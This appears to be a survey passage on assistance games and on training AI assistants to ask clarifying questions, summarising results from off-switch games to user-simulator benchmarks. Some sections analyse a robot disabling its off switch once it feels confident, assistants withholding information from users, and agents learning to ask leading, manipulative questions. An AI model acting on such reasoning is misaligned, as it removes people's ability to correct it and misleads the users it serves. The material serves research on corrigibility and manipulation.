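If people choose their actions to teach a robot, it can learn more from those actions by assuming that they are teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. They call a person literal if she just pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that inform the robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that she is pedagogic.

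Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that crossing the grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal person would always take the pavement if the grass were forbidden, and half the time if it were allowed, so a literal robot now thinks there is a one in three chance that it is allowed. A pedagogic person would have crossed the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was. A pragmatic robot assumes the person is pedagogic and therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden, even if the person it saw just happened to take the pavement.

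Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake does at least as much damage as the opposite one in any game where both parties receive the same payoff. Write U for that payoff, H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because teaching is meant to get a person better results from a literal robot. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

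They then tested both robots on recordings of 60 people playing a grid game, where each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. In half the conditions, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although this difference was not significant.

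One reason is that people taught less consistently than the model assumed. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the participants who had a learner better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot should still have been ahead. Giving it a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring their goals.

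Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot on other grounds. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left. The person places one, then the robot places the other. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 0.2. If the person wants A, she puts her block at the side. But someone who wants B does that half the time too, so the literal robot raises its probability for A to only

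0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot puts its block on top and builds B. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted B. Either way, she gets B. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one in three.

The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would avoid any confusion by putting her block on top. It therefore reads a block at the side as a request for A. If the robot's initial probabilities match what people want, the chances of getting the right shape are:

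| Person and robot | Wants A | Wants B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic person, literal robot | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal person, literal robot | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal person, pragmatic robot | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The overall figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking. But with a literal robot, people who want the unlikely shape never get it, whatever they do. With a pragmatic robot, everyone can get what they want once they understand how it interprets their moves. Which robot is better therefore depends on whether people can learn this, and on how bad it is to be unable to correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their argument with proofs and calculations for this small example, but they did not test either robot with people.

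### The off-switch game

The same question of correction arises when the person can stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act without letting the person stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

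Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which, and the robot doesn't.

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without letting her stop it | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 |
| Defer to a person who errs 40% of the time | 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2 |
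| Defer to a person who errs half the time | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 |

If she errs with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. The robot should leave the switch enabled as long as e is below 40%. It gains from deferring because she is more likely to press the switch when the action is bad. If lightning triggered the switch at random, or the robot treated her as part of the environment, there would be no such connection, and deferring would only reduce the chance of an action worth 2 on average.

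Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work this out for a robot whose belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action of value U. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and her decision depends strongly on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool is on the losing side of this sum, since it knows what it should do and the child's decisions would depend very little on whether the car is driving well.

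A flat error rate simplifies the arithmetic, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues more plausibly assume Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people err less when more is at stake. Someone who errs 30% of the time when the stakes are 10 would then err about 48% of the time when they are 1, and almost never when they are 100. With the same 0.6 chance that the action is good, the robot should go ahead when the stakes are 1 and defer to the person when they are 100. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

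This argument for deferring has several conditions:

- The robot's aim really is to maximise her utility, and its uncertainty about that utility is genuine.
- She can tell whether the planned action is good for her, at least most of the time.
- The robot has a fair estimate of how often she errs. If it thinks she errs 45% of the time when the true figure is 10%, it will act and get 2 instead of 5.
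- Waiting for her costs nothing.
- Her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot very unsure about the person's goal, so that it always defers, makes it less useful because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the agent thinks it already knows

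As an agent learns from other sources, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. If the robot's probability that the action is good is p, and the stakes are the same 10 and −10, it should defer only if her error rate is below 1 − p, its own chance of being wrong. At p = 0.6, the limit is 40%. If a year of reading her mail raises p to 0.98, the limit falls to 2%, and few people are that reliable.

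If the 98% is accurate, she loses nothing by this, because the robot gets her what she wants more often than she would by deciding herself. But the assistant in the earlier example was 98% sure when it should have been 73% sure, because it misjudged how carefully its user plans. Suppose its user errs 10% of the time. The assistant calculates that acting is worth 9.6 and deferring 8.8, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 4.6 and deferring 6.3, so the error in the assistant's model deprives its user of the switch when she most needs it.

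Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise a related limitation. If the robot has other ways to learn her preferences, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself. With the original numbers, suppose it could learn what she wants with 95% accuracy by studying her for a week. Disabling the switch and studying her would be worth 5.5, compared with 3 for deferring to someone who errs 30% of the time.

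An alternative is to change the robot's utility function so that the robot loses no utility when it is switched off. Soares and colleagues tried this in 2015, and according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty about the person's goal, by contrast, gives the robot a reason to accept correction, but that reason is only as reliable as the robot's beliefs. A designer who wants the switch to work even when those beliefs are wrong has to protect it in a way that doesn't depend on them.

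### Helping people build houses

Assistance games are so hard to solve that for years researchers studied them mainly in tiny examples. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work had about ten or fewer possible goals. In general, the computation needed to solve a game in which two parties have different information can grow doubly exponentially with the game's size. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removed one of those exponentials by reducing assistance games to POMDPs, but large POMDPs are still intractable.

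Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the block-building video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even with adjustments, it built only about 7% of the house. The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates learning to predict from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations before each move, much as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does. With the same simulated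 person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight kinds of simulated person as training partners for the assistant. They used 18 recordings of five people building houses, half of them with an experienced player helping. Simulated people that only maximised their reward built much faster than real people and predicted their moves poorly. Those that only imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning came closest to real people's behaviour overall and also produced the best assistants. Assistants trained with the pure reward-maximisers did worst, which is evidence against relying on Boltzmann-rationality alone.

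They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict what a person would do next. The other was the same model, further trained to imitate the human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
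| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

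This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but the study was small, and a house plan is an unusually clear goal. The plan stays the same throughout, and a program can check every block against it during training. Nobody can check a rearranged week against a user's wishes in that way. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out the full training process behind current chatbots, which they considered hard to apply to the game. Because they trained the assistant with a fixed simulated person, they didn't work out how a person would change her behaviour to teach it.

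Work in 2026 has mostly added theory rather than larger tests. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games that are easy to solve because every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it, as with the blocks. Their method checks for this property in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each party has.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who interact many times. The person's private information can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only her actions. They give the first efficient learning methods with a proven bound on how far the pair's reward can fall below a fixed fraction of the best joint policy's reward. The bound holds only if the person also follows a learning method, which a designer can't impose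 on a user.

### Reasons to hide things from the person

In the models described so far, both parties could see the whole state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study the case where each sees only part of it. They ask whether an assistant with exactly the same goal as the person would ever reduce what she can see. An action counts as interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the person more information. They find three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

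One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a person observes is to send a message. Suppose an assistant knows that a software release is unsafe, but can only communicate with the engineer by blanking out a panel on her screen. If they both understand a blank panel as "don't release", blanking it is the best choice, even though she loses the readings. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal solution sometimes requires such actions. They also prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. In their experiments, assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere.

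Another reason to hide facts from her is to find out what she wants. If she always picks whatever looks best right now, the assistant may learn more about her preferences by hiding some facts and seeing what she chooses. This reason does not apply if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she prefers.

The third comes from modelling her as Boltzmann-rational. Suppose room A is always better than room B for her meeting, by 9 on half of all days and by 1 on the others. She knows this but not which kind of day it is. With β = 1, she acts on the average difference of 5 and picks the wrong room 0.7% of the time. If the assistant tells her that today's difference is 1, she picks the wrong room 27% of the time. Compared with always taking B, she gains an average of 4.97 without this information and 4.87 with it, so the assistant does better by not telling her.

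The gain of 0.1 comes entirely from an assumption about how people make mistakes. If she would look more closely when the difference is small, the assistant has withheld a fact without any benefit. She also can't correct a mistake in the assistant's model of the rooms if she never sees the details.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. But real users rarely know the policy. An engineer who doesn't know what a blank panel means will probably think her screen is broken.

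### Several people, and people who are still finding out

In a game with one person, the person and the assistant share a reward, so the person has no reason to mislead it. But when an assistant serves several people, impossibility theorems about voting apply, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, so people may act strategically and make their preferences harder to learn.

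Suppose the user prefers Thursday by 2, her colleague prefers Friday by 3, and the assistant maximises the total. It should choose Friday, but it will choose Thursday if the user claims to prefer Thursday by 4. Fickinger and colleagues study a game where people have to show their preferences by acting on them, so misleading the robot means giving up something they value. If the user could only make her claim believable by cancelling another meeting worth 3 to her, she would lose more than the 2 she would gain from getting Thursday. This reduces the incentive to exaggerate, but doesn't settle whether the assistant should add up the two people's preferences at all.

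The basic game also assumes that the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns her own reward by trying things. A user in a new job, for example, may not know yet whether she works better in the morning or the afternoon. If the assistant treats her first week of choices as a settled preference and plans the following months around it, she may never try the alternative.

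## How language-model agents learn to plan a conversation

The house-building assistant trained in a game where a program could check every block. Assistants built on language models learn much of their behavior from people's ratings of their replies, and the usual way of collecting those ratings discourages them from asking questions.

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then typically use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare several possible next replies to a conversation and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The raters judge only the next reply, so if it is a question, they don't see what the assistant would do with the answer.

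Suppose ten users each tell the calendar assistant to move their meeting with Sam, and each knows a Sam in sales and a Sam in legal. Six users mean the Sam in sales and four mean the Sam in legal.

| What the raters see | Guess Sam in sales | Ask which Sam |
|---|---|---|
| The next reply | 6 of 10 get what they wanted | 0 of 10 |
| The next reply, the user's answer and the reply after that | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

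Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why language models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. For example, GPT-4 and Gemini both assumed which sport the user meant when answering a question about football. The explanation is speculative, but their experiments give it some support.

### Judging a reply by what comes after it

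Zhang and colleagues label replies by their later results:

1. They take a question to which several people gave different answers, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wants.
2. The model drafts six clarifying questions. In one version of the method, it also drafts a direct answer.
3. A second model plays each user and responds to each clarifying question.
4. The assistant gives each user a final answer.
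5. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies, and wins any tie.
6. Further training makes the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely.

They tested this on three small models with 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of which had more than one acceptable answer. GPT-4 played the users. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the wanted answers it finds.

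| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after learning from examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later results | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later results | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

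Training on later results beat training on ratings of single replies by 4.4 to 5.6 points, even though the reward model that produced those ratings was trained on 3.8 million comparisons.

Some of the gain from asking may come from hints in the simulated user's responses. Llama 3 also did better on unambiguous questions when it asked first, scoring 42.9 instead of 31.2. The simulated user has the intended answer, and although Zhang and colleagues rejected any response that contained it, a response can still hint at it. A real user who asks when a bridge opened can't give such a hint, because they don't know the date.

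The models also learned what to ask much better than when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask or answer answered 44% of questions directly. Its choices matched people's judgement of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It did better at choosing to answer directly when the question was clear and it had the right answer, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choice.

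The labels penalize asking a question only when asking and acting directly would otherwise tie. If 99 users in 100 meant Sam in sales, asking would still beat assuming so by 100 to 99. But with the penalties used earlier for the Thursday review, an assistant that was 99% sure would act without asking.

### Sampling the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and include the user's effort. They score a reply m by the average quality of the conversations that could follow it:

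MR(m) = E[R(c, m, f)]

where c is the conversation so far and f stands for the future turns. The reward for a whole conversation is

R = task success − min(λ · length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Another language model simulates the user, because having people continue every conversation several times would be too expensive. The method samples a few continuations, each limited to a few turns, and averages their rewards.

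In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, assuming that she also wants to convert everything to lower case and drop common words. The other asks about such choices. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. Both replies scored zero when only the immediate result counted, because the first contained wrong code and the second contained none. When the reward also covered the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher.

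Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on writing, coding and mathematics. They compared it with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask follow-up questions.

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to its target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
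| Interactivity when writing documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the better baseline, or 1.8 to 4 points from low starting scores. Interactivity rose far more, but the training reward included a language model's rating of interactivity, so the model had been trained to do well on this measure.

The human study is better evidence. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and took users 10.4% less time. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Of the people who worked with CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Some CollabLLM users still complained that it asked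 for information they had already given.

CollabLLM simulates future turns only during training. The finished model follows a learned policy and writes each reply without comparing the conversations that might follow. REVOIR, the clarification method described earlier, simulates the user's answers every time it considers a question. This takes more computation, but it lets the agent use facts about the current user that were not in its training data.

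### Rewarding whole interactions

An agent that edits software or searches the web takes many steps between messages to the user. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, treat asking the user as one more tool the agent can call, and give one reward for the whole session. Their training environment, UserVille, uses a language model to make precise task descriptions vague. The agent gets the vague description and can ask questions of a simulated user, which has the precise one.

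The reward adds up task success, the effort that questions require, and how well the agent follows the user's preferences about interaction. The effort part works like this:

| Questions in the session | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| All have answers in the precise description | +0.05 in total |
| One that the user can't answer | −0.1 each |
| One that the user would have to investigate | −0.5 each |

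If preferences are not counted, an agent with a task score of 0.8 gets 0.85 overall if it asked two easy questions, and 0.3 if one question required the user to read code.

The main test was finding which functions in a program need to change. Vague descriptions lowered the score of an agent that couldn't ask from 64.5 to 44.1. Letting an untrained model ask made no difference, because it asked poor questions. These are the results with vague descriptions:

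| Agent | Task score | Sessions with only easy questions or none needed | Followed the user's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
| Base model, before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained on task success alone | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Trained on task success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Trained on all three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success alone gave the highest task score but made the agent worse at following preferences. Without the reward for easy questions, the agent increasingly asked users things they couldn't answer or would have to look up. When trained on task success, easy questions and following preferences together, the agent succeeded on about 36% of full repair tasks with vague descriptions, up from 29%. With precise descriptions, its success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

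Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents in 300 sessions. On average, the participants rated the trained agent 3.75, its base model 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. The trained agent solved 71% of the problems, compared with 85% for GPT-5, so people seem to have valued how it worked with them. In 79% of cases they thought it asked about the right number of questions.

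But the agent asked something in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and some people found its questions excessive or generic. It also asked more questions that required real effort, which training was meant to prevent. The reward may have encouraged this, since it penalizes an easy question only if the user has a preference against it. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulator's estimate of effort differs from people's. The participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, which most users wouldn't have.

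Other methods reward the questions themselves. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards an agent for when and what it asks, without an explicit reward for finishing the task, and reports higher success in shorter dialogues. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to question the user before a long research job begins. It models the conversation as a POMDP in which the user's intention is the hidden state, and rewards each question for the information it gains. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains an agent to ask about incomplete software requests, with a reward made up of four equal parts:

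- whether the request already contains the answer
- whether the questions are specific to this request
- whether a user could answer them
- whether the answers concern the kinds of information that most affect success.

The last two parts come from studying which missing details cause failures and which questions users can realistically answer. Such rewards are easier to compute than the result of a long task, but an agent can earn them by asking questions that look good and then failing to use the answers.

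### Planning a question or asking from habit

An agent that asks a question before every task will sometimes do better than one that never asks, even if it has only picked up a habit. The simplest check is to compare how often it asks when a request is ambiguous and when it is clear. Wu and colleagues tried this with reading-comprehension questions that CollabLLM had not trained on:

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d′ |
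|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 16% | 10% | 0.32 |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% | 0.69 |

The last column applies a measure from signal detection theory to these rates:

d′ = z(asks when ambiguous) − z(asks when clear)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It measures how well the model tells the two cases apart, however readily it asks, and is 0 for a model that asks equally often in both. By this measure, training made Llama ask more and also choose better. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, told the cases apart about as well but rarely asked.

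The agent trained by Sun and colleagues also learned to ask questions mainly when a task was vague. Its rate of asking rose from 50% to 100% on vague software tasks and from 51% to 85% on vague research tasks, but stayed low on precise ones.

An agent could pass, however, by learning that vague wording calls for a question. To find out whether it considers what the answer is worth, a tester has to keep the wording the same and change the situation. For the request about Sam, the test could look like this:

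| Situation | Always asks | Asks if the wording is vague | Plans its questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sams, user available | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| The request gives Sam's surname | Asks | Acts | Acts |
| Both Sams are in the same meeting | Asks | Asks | Acts |
| The user is on a ten-hour flight and the meeting is in an hour | Asks | Asks | Decides alone or leaves it |
| The user will notice a mistake and can undo it with one click | Asks | Asks | Acts |

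The situations must be new to the agent, because otherwise it may have learned a separate rule for each one. The test can show whether the agent's questions depend on what the user is likely to answer and what difference the answer would make. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the agent simulates the user's answers internally, since training could have given it a policy that covers all these cases.

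### Tests with a user who holds something back

Several benchmarks now include a user with information the agent needs. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), a successor called τ²-bench also lets the user act on the shared environment. The agent may have to get the customer to do something the agent can't, such as restart a router, so its plan depends on the customer following instructions.

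*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes details that an agent needs and tests whether it notices. The agent discovers the gaps as it works, so it can't ask everything at the start. Without a way to ask, agents solve almost none of the tasks. The benchmark scores questions by combining precision P, the share of questions that addressed a real gap, with recall R, the share of gaps the agent resolved:

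Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The score penalises indiscriminate asking but counts every useless question as equally bad. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on incomplete versions of existing command-line and software tasks, some of which involve protected information or restricted actions.

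The score on such a benchmark depends on who plays the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people in place of the simulated customer. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. It did better with most general-purpose language models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

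### How simulated users differ from people

The simulated customers were easier to serve. A simulator might open with its full name, email address, order number and date of purchase, whereas a person might say only that she needs help with a return. People also complained more when things went wrong. Zhou and colleagues counted several such differences:

| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o as the user |
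|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The index combined measures of behaviour, task results and ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. A prompt that told one simulator how people behave made some features more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human data are limited because the participants were also playing customers from written instructions, without their own money at stake.

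Checking the database, as τ-bench does, can't replace asking the customer whether an interaction succeeded. People judged 70.6% of the interactions that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues note that other researchers have found errors in the benchmark, which may explain some of the disagreement. The check also can't distinguish an agent that failed from one that correctly refused something company policy forbids. Language models acting as judges rated the agent's manner much higher than people did.

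Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulated user moved an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also had people in four countries work with the agent on 18 tasks, chosen so that its success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. The rate with people in the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%, but it was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was about 19 points.

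The errors also varied with difficulty. On tasks where the agent failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Some improvement was expected, because an agent that fails a task five times will sometimes succeed on the sixth. This selection effect can't explain why the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

### What a simulator teaches the agent

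CollabLLM and UserVille use a simulator as the response model in training, so the agent learns what works on that simulator. As in the earlier calendar example, asking can be the best option with a user who always answers but a poor one with a user who ignores half the questions. An assistant trained with a simulator that always answers would learn to ask the second user anyway. A simulator that provides every detail unprompted causes the opposite problem, because the assistant gets no practice at finding out what a user left out.

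*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested how the choice of simulator affects an assistant by training assistants with different simulators and having people compare them. Assistants trained with a language model playing a user did worse than one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. Giving the role-playing model a detailed persona helped but didn't close the gap. The assistants also did worse with simulators they hadn't trained with.

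User simulators are improving. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains them on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, which raised their score from 73.9 to 80.2 on τ-USI, a measure of how closely simulated users resemble people on τ-bench. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulator supply the reward as well as the user's messages. Small assistants trained this way met more of the requirements on a set of real-world tasks than those trained with a separate judge, and training took less computation. But if the simulator is wrong about people, the assistant has no other feedback to correct the error. Neither result shows that people prefer the resulting assistants, which is why Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tests with people.

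### Agents in everyday use

Records of real use avoid the problem of simulated users, but they don't show what would have happened if the agent had asked more or fewer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed, though experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks.

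Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its requests for clarification increased faster than people's interruptions. The commonest reasons for each were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
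| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | To do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Claude itself classified these sessions, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also seems to miss some questions worth asking, since in the largest group of interruptions people stepped in to supply something it lacked. But the agent couldn't always have known to ask for the correction.

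Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. This guideline corresponds to the middle column of the test above, although the trained model may be more selective. Anthropic also advises against requiring people to approve every action, because that causes friction without necessarily making agents safer.

One alternative is to have software review the agent's actions first. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a classifier that can block a risky action and explain the problem to the agent, which often finds a safer way to continue. The company reports that this mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Some of its business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but these figures don't show how much interruptions fell because the first is a share of chats and the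 second is a share of actions.

A classifier can catch a dangerous command more easily than a harmless-looking step the user wanted to decide on herself. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people usually state the result they want much more explicitly than what the agent may do to achieve it. Someone who asks an assistant to look into flights may still expect to choose the flight.

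## When planning a person's response becomes manipulation

An assistant that leaves the choice of flight to its user can still affect which one she picks, through the flights it lists, their order and its comments on them. If it can predict her reaction to each version of the list, it can also find the version that serves its own score best. The argument that such agents will manipulate people has three premises:

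1. The agent predicts how its actions will change what people believe and choose.
2. Its score depends on what they choose.
3. It searches for the actions with the highest score.

The agent will therefore influence people's behavior wherever doing so raises its score. Sadigh's car influenced drivers because its designers rewarded it for doing so, but the argument also applies to agents whose designers never intended them to influence anyone.

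The calendar assistant can ask about moving the Thursday review with a neutral question ("Would you like the review on Thursday or Friday?") or a leading one ("Friday works better for everyone, so shall I move the review?"). The user agrees to the move 80% of the time when the question is neutral and 95% when it is leading. Assume that she wanted the move in the 80% of cases and didn't want it in the 15% that the leading question adds.

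| What earns points | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each approval, less 1 for asking | 8 − 1 = 7 | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 |
| 10 for a move she wanted beforehand, −20 for one she didn't, less 1 for asking | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 |

An assistant scored on her approvals will ask the leading question, while one scored on matching what she wanted beforehand will ask the neutral one. The neutral question scores 7 under both rules, so a designer who tested only that question would not notice that the rules differ.

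An agent may also never find the leading question. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that limited data, too little training or a poor search can keep a system from acting on an incentive. A system with little power over people gains little by trying to change them. The argument therefore applies most strongly to capable agents whose messages people act on.

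### Influence, persuasion, deception and manipulation

Every agent that deals with people influences them, so a definition of manipulation has to pick out some kinds of influence and leave the rest. Carroll, Chan and colleagues review the existing definitions and find that they draw on four things: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether people are unaware of it, and whether it harms them. They separate the neighbouring terms roughly as follows:

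| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Influence | Any effect on what a person believes, wants or does |
| Persuasion | She knows that someone is trying to change her mind, and she accepts it |
| Coercion | She knows, but the other party has left her only one acceptable option |
| Deception | Someone intends her to believe something that they themselves think is false |
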